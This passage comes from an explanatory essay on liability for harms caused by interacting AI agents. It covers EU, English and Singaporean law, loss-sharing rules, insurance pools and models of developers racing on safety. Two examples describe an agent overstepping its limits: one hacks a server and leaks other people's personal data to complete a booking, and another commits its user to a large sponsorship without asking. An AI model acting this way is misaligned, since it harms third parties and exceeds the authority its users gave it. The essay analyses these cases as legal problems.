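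The Directive is nearly useless to the wholesaler. Only natural persons can claim, so an incorporated business is excluded. A florist trading under her own name is a natural person, but she could not claim for her stock because the Directive does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes. Financial loss alone, without personal injury, damage to property or damage to private data, does not support a claim either.

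The wholesaler is left with national fault law, which varies by country. French law requires a person at fault to repair the damage caused, with no general exclusion for lost money. German law protects property but not wealth as such, so a German court would again have to decide what happened to the flowers. The wholesaler could cite a 1970 Federal Court of Justice decision about a canal wall that collapsed and trapped a ship for months. The court treated the loss of use as an injury to the owner's property. A van trapped for one day is a much weaker case, so the wholesaler would have to base the claim on the rotten flowers.

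The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to address this gap. It would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims against operators. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The presumption might have helped the wholesaler, but the disclosure rule probably would not have, since an agent that buys plastic trays is unlikely to count as high-risk.

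### England and Singapore

English law has no statute on AI liability, but the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics led by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, has issued a statement on the subject. The statement is not binding, but lawyers expect it to influence courts. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the panel thinks it "highly likely" that a developer "and/or" deployer would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much would depend on the system's capabilities, its autonomy, and how closely someone supervised it or should have.

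This wording fits one system better than several. "And/or" leaves open how the developer and the deployer share liability, and a joint failure may involve three developers and three deployers. The foreseeable-acts test is also hard to apply. In the tray case, each act was foreseeable, since purchasing agents buy trays and sales agents sell them, but the loop between them was a surprise. The panel's formula does not settle whether a firm must anticipate how another firm's agent will respond.

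The panel also discusses contributory negligence, under which a victim's own fault can reduce their damages but never remove them. A court could reduce the ready-meal maker's damages if the maker had ignored its agent's first strange orders, but not those of the wholesaler or the neighbour, who did nothing wrong. If several firms are liable to them for the same indivisible damage, each owes the full amount, and the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets the firms divide it among themselves.

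English courts also restrict claims for lost money, but one distinction they make helps the wholesaler. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a contractor cut a power cable and stopped a factory's furnace. The factory recovered for the metal that spoiled inside and the lost profit on it, but not for the batches it could have made while the power was off. The wholesaler's rotten flowers resemble the spoiled metal, while the orders it missed later in the day resemble the lost batches. The wholesaler could also claim in public nuisance, which English law allows when someone suffers particular damage from an obstructed highway.

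The neighbour may have a strict liability claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, because the Act covers damage to private property. It is doubtful whether an agent supplied as pure software counts as a product under the Act. The Act does not cover damage to business property.

Singapore's courts are more willing to consider a negligence claim when the victim has lost only money. Since *Spandeck Engineering* (2007), they have used the same test for every kind of loss. The wholesaler would have to show that its loss was foreseeable, that its relationship with a defendant was close enough to create a duty of care, and that no policy reason weighed against imposing one.

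IMDA's May 2026 discussion paper suggests that closeness will be hard to establish, judging by an article in The Business Times in which an executive of the government's technology agency discusses it. In the paper's example, a personal assistant agent has to book its user into a class at midnight. The server with her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it and leaks other people's personal information. The company that built the model had never heard of the company whose server the agent attacked, so it may be hard to say that the model's builder should have had that company in mind. Courts have recognised duties between strangers before, but a duty that runs through a chain of five companies would extend the idea further. The wholesaler and the ready-meal maker are closer than that, because they share an access road.

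The existing Singaporean case on automated trading gives little guidance. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a glitch led an algorithm to sell cryptocurrency at 250 times the market rate, and the court looked at what its programmer had intended. That worked because the program always followed fixed instructions, whereas a language model has no comparable set of instructions for a court to examine. The dispute was also between a cryptocurrency exchange and a trader who used it, so no outsider was involved.

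### Whether existing doctrine is enough

David McIlwaine of Pinsent Masons reads the UK statement as rejecting the idea that AI has created a legal vacuum. He thinks the existing law of contract, negligence, product liability and causation can generally handle disputes over AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* disagrees and describes a "legal attribution gap". Technical protocols can show that someone authorised an agent to act, but not who is legally responsible for its actions, and courts work too slowly to settle that afterwards. The paper calls for some caution because it proposes a registration system that its own authors designed, but agents do act quickly and the records are scattered.

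One way to compare these views is to ask what would change if a human buyer, salesman and website editor had sent the thirty lorries. The wholesaler would have the same trouble recovering lost money and showing that anyone was careless. AI did not create those obstacles, and a law about AI agents would not necessarily remove them. But the people could testify. The buyer could explain why the listing alarmed him, and a court could ask whether he should have telephoned the salesman. With agents, the wholesaler depends on logs that the three firms may not have kept.

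McIlwaine is therefore mostly right about which claims are available, though his critics have mostly been right about proof. New doctrine seems necessary mainly where existing rules require that someone was careless and the carelessness was a failure to test agents together, because no firm has a clear duty to arrange such a test with its competitors.

### How the claims end

In the table, the wholesaler sues the three operators and the neighbour sues whoever is easiest to reach. The entries are estimates of how courts would apply existing rules to interacting agents, which they have not yet done.

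| Place | What the wholesaler must prove, and against whom | Where its claim probably fails | The neighbour's prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | That one operator, most plausibly the marketplace, was careless and contributed to the loss | Courts may treat it as lost money alone; each firm can show sensible instructions | Good against either careless contractor, for the full economic loss; possible against a developer |
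| European Union | Fault by an operator under national law; the Directive gives it no claim | Proof of fault; in Germany, also the need for damaged property | Good against the developer of a defective agent covered by the new Directive; otherwise depends on older or national law |
| England | Carelessness by an operator and physical damage to the flowers, or particular damage from an obstructed highway | Whether a firm should have foreseen the loop | Good in negligence against a careless contractor; uncertain under the 1987 Act |
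| Singapore | A foreseeable loss, a close enough relationship with an operator, and carelessness | Closeness to the defendant, and proof | Good against a careless contractor; harder against a developer |

The wholesaler may give up its claim because of the cost of suing, before a court applies any of these rules. In the United States each side usually pays its own lawyers, and experts who can read three companies' logs are expensive, so the wholesaler could win $90,000 and keep little of it. In England the loser usually pays much of the winner's costs, so if the wholesaler lost, it could have to pay much of three opponents' costs.

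## Choosing a rule for sharing the loss

A liability rule for joint failures should get victims paid and make operators buy every safeguard that saves more than it costs. The earlier example of two operators can show whether a rule does both. A failure causes a $1,000,000 loss, and each operator can buy a safeguard for $30,000. The yearly chance of failure is 12% with no safeguards, 7% with one and 3% with two, so the total cost is lowest when both operators buy one.

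### Four rules and two operators

The table gives each operator's expected yearly cost, including the price of its own safeguard. Where only one operator buys a safeguard, the buyer's cost comes first.

| Rule | Neither buys | Only one buys | Both buy | What the operators do | Expected loss left with the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, split equally | $60,000 each | $65,000 and $35,000 | $45,000 each | Neither buys | $0 |
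| Negligence: an operator without a safeguard pays the whole loss | $60,000 each | $30,000 and $70,000 | $30,000 each | Both buy | $30,000 |
| Each operator pays the full loss; the surplus goes to a fund | $120,000 each | $100,000 and $70,000 | $60,000 each | Both buy | $0 |
| Strict liability to the victim; care decides the operators' shares | $60,000 each | $30,000 and $70,000 | $45,000 each | Both buy | $0 |

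Under the equal split, neither operator buys a safeguard, because it costs $30,000 and saves its buyer at most $25,000. The victim gets full payment, but the failure is four times as likely as it needs to be.

A negligence rule reverses the choice. An operator with a safeguard owes nothing, so it pays only the $30,000 for the safeguard. An operator without one expects to pay $60,000 if the other operator also lacks one, because they split the loss, and $70,000 if the other has one. Both therefore buy the safeguard. Neither is then negligent, so the victim bears the remaining 3% chance of losing $1,000,000.

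If each operator must pay the full loss, buying a safeguard cuts its expected payment by $50,000 when the other has no safeguard and by $40,000 when the other has one. Either saving exceeds the safeguard's $30,000 price, so both buy. After a failure they pay a total of $2,000,000, half to the victim and half to a fund.

In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) gave the general reason for letting the payments exceed the loss. Team members who divide a joint result among themselves have an incentive to free-ride, and an outsider can correct this by running a scheme in which the payments do not add up to the result. Here the second safeguard requires two shares of more than 75% each, and the fund takes the excess.

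One problem with the fund is that the victim and both operators can all gain by settling privately. If they settle for $1,400,000, the victim gains $400,000, each operator saves $300,000, and the fund gets nothing. Operators who expect such a deal will plan on paying $700,000 each, so the second safeguard would save its buyer only $28,000, and only one operator would buy one. To prevent this, the law would have to make operators report every failure and pay the fund before anyone could settle.

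Charging both firms in full can also end a trade that earns more than it costs. If each firm earns $50,000 a year from its agents' dealings, the trade brings in $100,000 and costs $90,000 in total. But each firm faces costs of $60,000, so it will stop trading. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) describes a related rule by Miceli and Segerson that charges each firm for the extra damage it causes. This rule leads firms to take the right precautions and to enter the business only when they should, but trading agents are a harder case because neither firm earns anything without the other. One remedy is for the fund to return its surplus to all operators in equal yearly sums, so long as no operator's refund depends on its own failures.

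The fourth rule avoids the surplus because the operators together always owe the victim exactly the loss. If only one of them has a safeguard, the other must pay everything. An operator whose partner has a safeguard then faces a cost of $45,000 if it buys one too and $70,000 if it doesn't, so it buys. Making the careless operator pay any share above about 64% is enough to make both buy. This works even though the payments add up exactly to the loss, because each payment depends on what the operator did as well as on whether a failure happened. *Reforming Torts and Reducing Accidents* (Friedman, 2018) describes a similar "liability-sharing rule", in which the parties' levels of care determine their shares and the court need not find that anyone should have acted differently.

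On these numbers the fourth rule is the best of the four. It pays the victim in full, and both operators buy their safeguards.

### What the results assume

The theory behind these comparisons predates AI agents. According to *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort*, Brown (1973) gave accident law its first formal economic model in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*, and he and most of his followers assumed that people were all alike and indifferent to risk. Landes and Posner (1980) analyzed accidents with more than one wrongdoer in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*. Kornhauser and Revesz (1989) examined the rules courts use to divide damages in *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* and concluded that several are inefficient.

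Their later survey considers two firms that dump waste in one landfill, where each extra load does more damage than the last. Under negligence with joint and several liability, both firms take proper care. If one is careful, the other must pay for all the damage its extra waste causes. If both were careless, they would together owe more than they had gained, so at least one would do better by being careful. Under strict liability, both dump too much because part of the cost of one firm's extra load falls on the other. The two-operator example has the same structure because the first missing safeguard adds $40,000 to the expected loss and the second adds $50,000. The example's first two rows agree with their findings.

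Negligence works less well with several liability. Kornhauser and Revesz assume that a careless firm owes only the loss that proper care would have prevented. If only one operator has a safeguard, the missing safeguard adds $40,000 to the expected loss. The careless operator owes half of that, and nobody owes the other half because the careful operator did nothing wrong. Going without a safeguard therefore costs the careless operator $20,000 and saves $30,000, so only one of the two operators buys one.

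Rules that depend on an operator's care work only if a court can observe that care. A court can easily check whether a purchasing agent had a spending limit, but not whether two firms tested their agents together for long enough. Under the negligence rule, an operator with a careful partner will skip the safeguard unless it expects a court to catch the omission at least 43% of the time. Under the fourth rule, 29% is enough, because an operator whose carelessness goes unnoticed still pays half the loss. Neither rule helps a victim who cannot identify the operators.

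The court must also demand the right amount of care. Suppose it wrongly requires a further precaution that costs one operator $15,000 and lowers the chance of failure from 3% to 2%. The precaution reduces the expected loss by only $10,000, but the operator buys it anyway, because under negligence an operator without it would bear the whole $30,000 expected loss. A court new to AI agents could easily make this mistake, or demand too little care.

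Negligence also gives careful firms no reason to limit how much of a risky activity they do, a weakness Steven Shavell analysed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose the two operators earn $40,000 each from their trade, which costs $90,000 in total, including the victim's losses. The trade should stop, because it costs more than the $80,000 it brings in. Under negligence, each firm pays $30,000 for a safeguard, keeps $10,000 and carries on, while the victim bears the remaining $30,000. Under the fourth rule, each firm faces a cost of $45,000, so it gives up the trade. This weakness matters particularly for agents because a firm can multiply their transactions at very little cost.

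Real companies may also fear ruin, unlike the firms in most of these models. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that payments exceeding the loss do not generally produce the best level of effort when people dislike risk. Among schemes whose payments equal the loss, he found that a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when things go badly, works in the widest range of cases. With two operators, one of them, chosen at random, would pay the entire $1,000,000. Each would still pay half on average, but a firm that could not survive the full bill might buy a safeguard anyway. Courts do not choose defendants at random, but joint and several liability comes close if the victim can sue either operator and the one that pays cannot recover from the other.

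### When one operator cannot pay or cannot be found

An operator that has no money or that nobody can identify has no reason to buy a safeguard, because no court can collect from it. The other operator's response depends on whether it must cover the first one's share of the loss.

Suppose strict liability applies. Under joint and several liability, the solvent operator bears the whole loss, so it buys the safeguard, which saves it $50,000 a year. Under several liability, it bears only half the loss. The safeguard would then save it only $25,000 a year, so it does not buy it. Failures are more frequent as a result, and the victim recovers only $500,000 after each one.

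Joint and several liability also gives operators a reason to care whom their agents deal with. If an operator has a safeguard and its partner does not, the operator expects to pay $35,000 a year if the partner can cover its half and $70,000 if the partner cannot. The operator should therefore want proof of identity or insurance before letting its agent trade with an unknown operator's agent. The drawback is that small firms with honest agents may be shut out of the larger marketplaces.

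Several liability can do better than joint and several liability when the remaining operator is not very rich. Suppose an automatic stop would cut the loss from a failure from $2,000,000 to $1,000,000 but leave the chance of failure at 10% a year. One operator has nothing. The other owns $1,000,000 and can install the stop for $30,000 a year. Under joint and several liability, a failure takes everything the second operator owns with or without the stop, so the stop saves it nothing. Under several liability, it owes half the loss, which is $1,000,000 without the stop and $500,000 with it. The stop then saves it an expected $50,000 a year, which is more than the stop costs. The operator therefore installs it, and a failure leaves the victim with $500,000 of unpaid loss instead of $1,000,000.

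Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect, because one firm's insolvency leads another to behave as if it were insolvent too. They conclude that neither rule is better at every level of wealth. Joint and several liability suits failures in which at least one likely defendant is large, such as a marketplace or a major developer. If every operator is small, it may do nothing more than bankrupt the most careful of them.

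The rules also affect what a claim is worth before trial. Kornhauser and Revesz consider a $100 claim against two equally responsible defendants, with a 50% chance of winning against each. Under several liability the claim is worth $50. Under joint and several liability it is worth $75 if the two chances are independent, because the victim needs to win only once, and $50 if the victim will either beat both or lose to both. The flower wholesaler's chances against each firm are probably closely linked, since all the firms would argue that nobody could have foreseen the loop. The chances are closer to independent for a neighbour suing two contractors over separate unchecked gauges.

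### An operator with $200,000

A liability rule can fail when the defendant can't pay for the full loss, even if there is only one defendant. Suppose an operator's agent has a 12% chance each year of causing a $1,000,000 loss, and a $30,000 safeguard would reduce that chance to 7%. The operator has $200,000 in assets, so it can't lose more than that. Under strict liability, its expected payment is $24,000 without the safeguard and $14,000 with it. The safeguard reduces the total expected loss by $50,000, but it saves the operator only $10,000, which is less than the safeguard costs, so the operator doesn't buy it.

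A negligence rule helps a little. A careful operator would owe nothing, so the safeguard would save it the full $24,000, but that is still too little to justify buying it. At these probabilities, a firm needs more than $250,000 in assets before the safeguard is worth buying under negligence, and more than $600,000 under strict liability. Larger companies can deliberately create the same problem by running their riskiest agents through a subsidiary with few assets.

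If a legislature knew which safeguard to require, it could require it by law. It could also make an additional party with more money liable, as several proposals for AI would do.

### Proposals for AI agents

A rule for chains of delegation could make the developer of the coordinating agent pay the victim first and then recover the others' shares from them. The victim would need to identify only that developer, which may also be able to set conditions for the other agents, such as keeping logs and carrying insurance. But many joint failures, including the tray case, have no coordinator, and a developer could avoid the role by letting its customers choose the partners.

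A supporter could reply that when agents meet on a platform, the platform can pay the victim first. The marketplace would then compensate the flower wholesaler and seek to recover the money from the buyer and the supplier. This would settle whom the victim sues and who bears the risk that another firm is bankrupt. It would not be enough to get firms to buy safeguards, because if the marketplace recovers equal shares from the others, each firm again bears only a fraction of the loss. The shares would have to depend on how much care each firm took, as in the fourth rule.

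*Acting with AI* would base liability on what the person and the system had agreed. In one of its cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had approved the goal but not this way of reaching it. The paper would therefore place liability on the developer or deployer, which let the agent commit him to a large payment without asking him. If he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to sign contracts, he would share the liability. If an agent pursued an aim nobody gave it, the user would owe nothing and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

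The evidence for this is the log of instructions, approvals and actions, which the likely defendant usually holds, so the paper argues that a court should treat missing or selective logs as evidence against the company that controlled them.

A more serious objection, for joint failures, is that the scheme divides responsibility between one person and one system. All three agents in the tray case did what their operators had told them to do, so none of them departed from an agreement. The paper's proposed standard of care partly answers this objection by requiring an agent to get confirmation before any step that is financially significant or affects third parties. The purchasing agent would probably have had to stop and ask long before the thirtieth lorry. But users may get into the habit of approving everything, as the paper notes, and a tired stock manager might have approved all thirty.

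The law of animals has inspired a third approach. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes how Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether somebody answers for them. A city's advice chatbot is like a Pomeranian, because it poses little risk and has a clear owner who must compensate anyone it harms. A system that ranks emergency patients is like a pit bull, which also has an owner but needs closer regulation. Openly shared models that thousands of people modify are like foxes, and dangerous systems that nobody controls are like wolves.

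Ownership is a sensible starting point for assigning liability, because an agent's owner is easier to identify than the cause of its behaviour. It helps less when the danger comes from a combination of agents. English common law traditionally made a dog's keeper strictly liable only if the keeper knew the dog was dangerous, and none of the three firms in the tray case could have known that about its own agent. A legislature could drop the knowledge requirement, but it would still need a rule for dividing the loss among three owners.

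Agents without owners, the "wolves", are the harder problem because there is nobody to sue. Weinstock proposes digital "dog tags" that state an agent's owner, identity, permissions and authority, and the three want regulation to keep untagged high-risk agents away from anything dangerous. For agents that nobody can trace to a person, he suggests making the agent itself legally liable, as a corporation is, with insurance pools or public compensation funds behind it. An agent without assets cannot pay a judgment, so the pool or fund would have to pay. The Hugging Face attack, which the magazine presents as one version of the wolf scenario, seems closer to the pit bull, because OpenAI owned those agents and was known to be responsible within days.

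Strict liability for developers is the simplest of the proposals. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues on economic grounds for leaning towards developer liability, because the law should place a loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Developers control an agent's design, training and safety protocols, while users usually understand little about them. Haykel suggests a milder rule than strict liability. A victim who showed that an agent had departed from published reliability methods or industry practice would raise a rebuttable presumption against the developer.

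The argument is weaker where operators control the cheapest safeguards. In the two-operator example, a rule that charged developers alone would leave both operators with no reason to spend $30,000. A developer that supplied both operators could restore that incentive through its contracts and prices, and would gain by doing so, since it could pay $60,000 for the two safeguards and cut its own expected liability by $90,000. But if the operators used different developers and each developer bore half the loss, each would save at most $25,000 by paying $30,000 for its customer's safeguard. Neither would pay, so the developers would have the same problem the operators had originally.

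Some legislators would reduce liability in exchange for outside checks. Haykel describes California's SB 813, as amended in May 2025, under which private auditors would certify developers and certified developers would gain a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The auditors would depend on developers for business, so they might compete by being lenient. A certificate could also remain valid after the safety methods behind it had become outdated. Haykel discusses narrower versions, and the best of these for bystanders would protect a developer only against claims from its own customers, who accepted the product, while still letting outsiders sue.

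### Insurance and pooled funds

None of these rules can make a firm pay money it does not have, but compulsory insurance can cover the shortfall and may also restore the firm's incentive to take precautions. If the operator with $200,000 had to insure the whole $1,000,000 loss, a fair premium, before the insurer's expenses, would be $120,000 without the safeguard and $70,000 with it. The operator would buy the safeguard because it would cut the premium by $50,000 and cost only $30,000. An operator that could not afford the combined $100,000 would close, which is the right result if the business earns less than the harm it is expected to cause.

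Insurance encourages care only if the insurer checks each operator's safeguards and sets premiums accordingly. If every operator pays the same premium, insurance gives none of them a reason to be careful, and insured firms may take less care than they did before. *Acting with AI* suggests using logs and confirmation steps to set premiums, but a premium for joint failures would also have to reflect how a firm's agent behaves with other firms' agents, and insurers have little data on that.

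Shared weaknesses make the problem worse. Suppose an insurer covers ten operators, each with a 3% yearly chance of a $1,000,000 loss. If the failures are independent, three or more will happen in the same year only about once in 360 years, so a reserve of $2,000,000 is nearly always enough. If all ten operators use one model and fail together, the insurer has a 3% chance each year of owing $10,000,000, even though its average yearly cost is still $300,000.

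Some insurers have responded by trying to limit their cover for AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. If the marketplace's general liability policy had such an exclusion, the wholesaler could still win its case, but a small defendant might have no money to pay. Other insurers are adding cover. *Acting with AI* mentions that HSB, part of Munich Re, announced AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026.

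Firms that cannot buy insurance can insure one another through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Shipowners have shared liability claims through mutual clubs since the nineteenth century. A mutual of AI operators would know the business better than an outside insurer, and its members would want to keep reckless firms out. But members would have to show competitors their failure records and safeguards, and a mutual whose members all relied on the same few models would be exposed to the weaknesses they had in common.

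A no-fault fund goes further and pays victims without anyone having to prove who was careless. Haykel cites the US vaccine injury programme, which has paid out more than $4 billion of industry money since the 1980s. The flower wholesaler might do well under such a scheme, since it would only have to show that the fund covered its kind of loss. Haykel warns that if joining is voluntary, the safest developers may stay out to avoid subsidising riskier ones. Firms may also spend less on safety if the fund pays for their failures. He suggests starting with a narrow field, such as unauthorised transactions by financial agents, where a pilot scheme could gather the missing data.

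For catastrophic losses, the most developed model comes from nuclear power. At the congressional panel that Keith covered, experts discussed compulsory AI insurance based on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Act combines private insurance with a promise by every reactor owner to help pay for any other owner's accident. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives these figures:

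| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Insurance for the site of the accident | $500 million |
| Second | All 95 covered reactors, up to $158.0 million each | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same reactors, up to 5% more each | About $0.8 billion |
| Total | | About $16.3 billion |

The industry owes nothing above the total, and Congress decides whether to pay more. The first layer is cheap for its size. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives an average 2025 premium of about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor. Owners pay for the second layer only after an accident, at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting all of it would take more than six years.

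In return for the cap, reactor owners must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims would not have to prove that anyone had been careless. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and claims and litigation eventually cost about $71 million. No accident has yet exceeded the first layer, so the second remains untested.

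Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry part of the cost of the worst possible accidents. The Congressional Research Service compares the cap with the damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima accident, which exceeded $90 billion according to media reports. Liability for a similar three-reactor accident in the United States would be capped at about $48 billion. Supporters reply that ordinary lawsuits might pay victims later or not at all, since a company with unlimited liability can go bankrupt and pay less than a capped pool would.

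Copying the Act for AI would be difficult. A reactor needs a federal licence, and the regulator can make insurance a condition of it, but no American agency licenses AI agents. Reactor owners are also easy to identify, whereas anyone setting up a pool for agents would have to decide whether developers, operators or platforms should contribute.

Equal contributions would weaken incentives too. Suppose ten developers joined a pool with a $500 million first layer, and one of them caused an $8 billion loss. Each would owe $750 million towards the rest. The developer at fault would pay about 9% of the loss from its own funds, while its nine rivals would pay 84%. The developers would have good reason to monitor one another's safety work, but less reason to spend money on their own. Haykel points to the US oil spill fund as a different arrangement. That fund can pay victims at once when the polluter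 cannot or will not, and then recovers the money from the polluter. If an AI pool did the same, the developer at fault would pay as much of the loss as it could, and its rivals would cover only the remainder.

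## Checking whether firms are in a race that lowers safety

A developer that had to pay for every disaster it caused might still skimp on safety, because a rival may win the customers first if it takes too long. Its choice depends on how much an earlier release is worth and how much time it saves by leaving out safety work. Researchers have built small mathematical models of this choice. The models are too simple to predict what any particular company will do, but they help identify which facts about an industry to look for.

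### Teams that don't know who is ahead

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models $n$ teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI then works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

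A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team receives $1 - e$. Armstrong and colleagues call $e$ "enmity", and it measures how much a team minds losing. At $e = 0$ the team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ losing is as bad as a disaster. A company may have a low $e$ without being generous. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to firms, points out that being first may not be worth much, or a disaster might wreck the economy that the loser also depends on.

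The value of $\mu$ determines how much a team gains by cutting safety. At $\mu = 1$, the least capable team can close the whole gap with the most capable one by dropping every precaution while the other keeps all of them. At $\mu = 4$, doing so closes only a quarter of the gap.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They all choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of a rival is worth $s - (1-e)s = es$, so the team gains $\varepsilon es/\mu$. The cut also makes its AI more likely to fail by $\varepsilon$, but this matters only if the team wins, so the cost is $\varepsilon/n$. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

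$$\frac{es}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

This holds when $\mu$ is below $en$. Otherwise, cutting doesn't pay and every team chooses full safety.

With $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, two teams choose $s = 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose $s = 0.2$, and the risk is 80%. If $e$ is 0.5 instead, two teams take no risk, but five still run a 60% risk.

The two teams with $e = 1$ would both prefer not to race. Each would have an expected payoff of 0.5 if both kept to full safety, compared with 0.25 at $s = 0.5$. But when both are at full safety, each has an incentive to lower its own. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 gains 0.01 in expected payoff from its better chance of winning and loses only 0.005 from the added risk.

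### When the disaster falls on outsiders

These teams have some reason to be careful because a disaster is a shared hazard, in which all of them would lose everything. If a disaster harmed only outsiders and nobody made the winner pay, the teams would lose nothing by cutting safety, and any team with $e$ above zero would take no precautions.

Changing this one assumption shows how much liability would stop such a race. There are still two firms, with $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, but a disaster now harms only outsiders, and the law makes the winner pay. If both firms are at full safety and one cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, which is worth 1% of the prize, and its chance of causing a disaster rises by half a percentage point. A firm therefore stays at full safety only if a disaster would cost it at least twice the prize. If a disaster would cost exactly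 the prize, both firms choose $s = 0.5$, and if it would cost two thirds of the prize or less, they take no precautions.

A developer that expected $100 billion from winning would thus have to face a $200 billion bill. It could pay that only if it had another $100 billion besides the prize, which is the same problem as with the operator that had $200,000 in assets, on a larger scale. A smaller bill can still reduce risk, since firms facing one equal to 80% of the prize would choose $s = 0.25$ instead of zero. But a law that makes developers pay for the harm they cause won't necessarily end a race if the prize is much larger than the harm.

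### Knowing how strong the rivals are

Suppose instead that every team knows every other team's capability. The strongest team then need only worry about the runner-up. If the leader is ahead by $\Delta$ and chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can draw level by choosing safety $s - \Delta$. Winning at that level is worth $s - \Delta$ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as $s$ is no more than $\Delta/e$, so the leader chooses $s = \Delta/e$, up to a maximum of 1.

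A leader with $e = 1$ and a lead of 0.3 therefore chooses $s = 0.3$. With a lead of almost nothing, it takes almost no precautions. The average lead among $n$ teams is $\mu/(n+1)$, so when $\mu$ is no greater than $e$ the risk is

$$1 - \frac{\mu}{e(n+1)}$$

With $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, the risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

More realistically, a team might know its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability $x$ then chooses a safety level of $s = x/(en - e + 1)$, capped at full safety. Weak teams take more risk than strong ones because they would probably lose otherwise. The table gives the chance of disaster under all three assumptions, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

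| $\mu$ | $e$ | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Armstrong and colleagues compare this ignorance with the situation in AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. The effect of secrecy between rivals is less clear. In these examples, public information is safer than private information when $\mu = 1$ and $e = 0.5$, but more dangerous when $\mu = 4$.

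The table contains one case in which more competitors make the race safer. With $\mu = 4$ and $e = 0.5$, and each team knowing only its own capability, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. The formula for this case is

$$\frac{(en - e + 1)^n}{(n+1)\,\mu^n}$$

With two teams, only a team with capability below 1.5 cuts safety. The winner is that weak only if both teams are, which happens 14% of the time, and the average risk is then one in three. With five teams, competition is fiercer and any team below 3 cuts safety. The winner is below 3 in 24% of cases, but the best of five such teams is usually close to 3 and cuts safety only a little, so the average risk in those cases is one in six. The overall risk is therefore slightly lower with five teams, at about 4%, than with two, at about 4.7%.

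This would be a poor reason to welcome more developers. The same formula gives a risk of about 3% for three or four teams, 6.4% for six and 12.5% for seven. The benefit requires that capability matters far more than corner-cutting, that rivals keep their capabilities secret, and that there are still only a few of them. Armstrong and colleagues consider splitting up teams useful only in very specific situations, and generally prefer to encourage mergers.

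### When a small lead doesn't guarantee victory

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. This gives close rivals an unusually strong reason to cut safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed the assumption for two states competing over a dangerous military technology. If $k_i$ is state $i$'s capability minus its safety, its chance of winning is

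$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i} + e^{mk_j}}$$

Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity, and $m$ measures how decisive a lead is. A state ahead by 0.1 wins 52% of the time when $m$ is 1, 62% when $m$ is 5 and 99% when $m$ is 50.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that making capabilities public can raise or lower risk. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, because the weaker one has little to gain by cutting safety, but they cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. Overall, public information is less risky than private information unless even a small lead is very likely to decide the race. The earlier warning about openness therefore applies best to a technology that improves by known steps, where the front-runner can be fairly sure of finishing first. If researchers are still searching among many possible methods, luck matters more and publishing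 capabilities is more likely to reduce risk.

A state can also race against a rival that is making little progress. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped drive the American project, and Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail. A developer that overestimates a competitor could make the same mistake.

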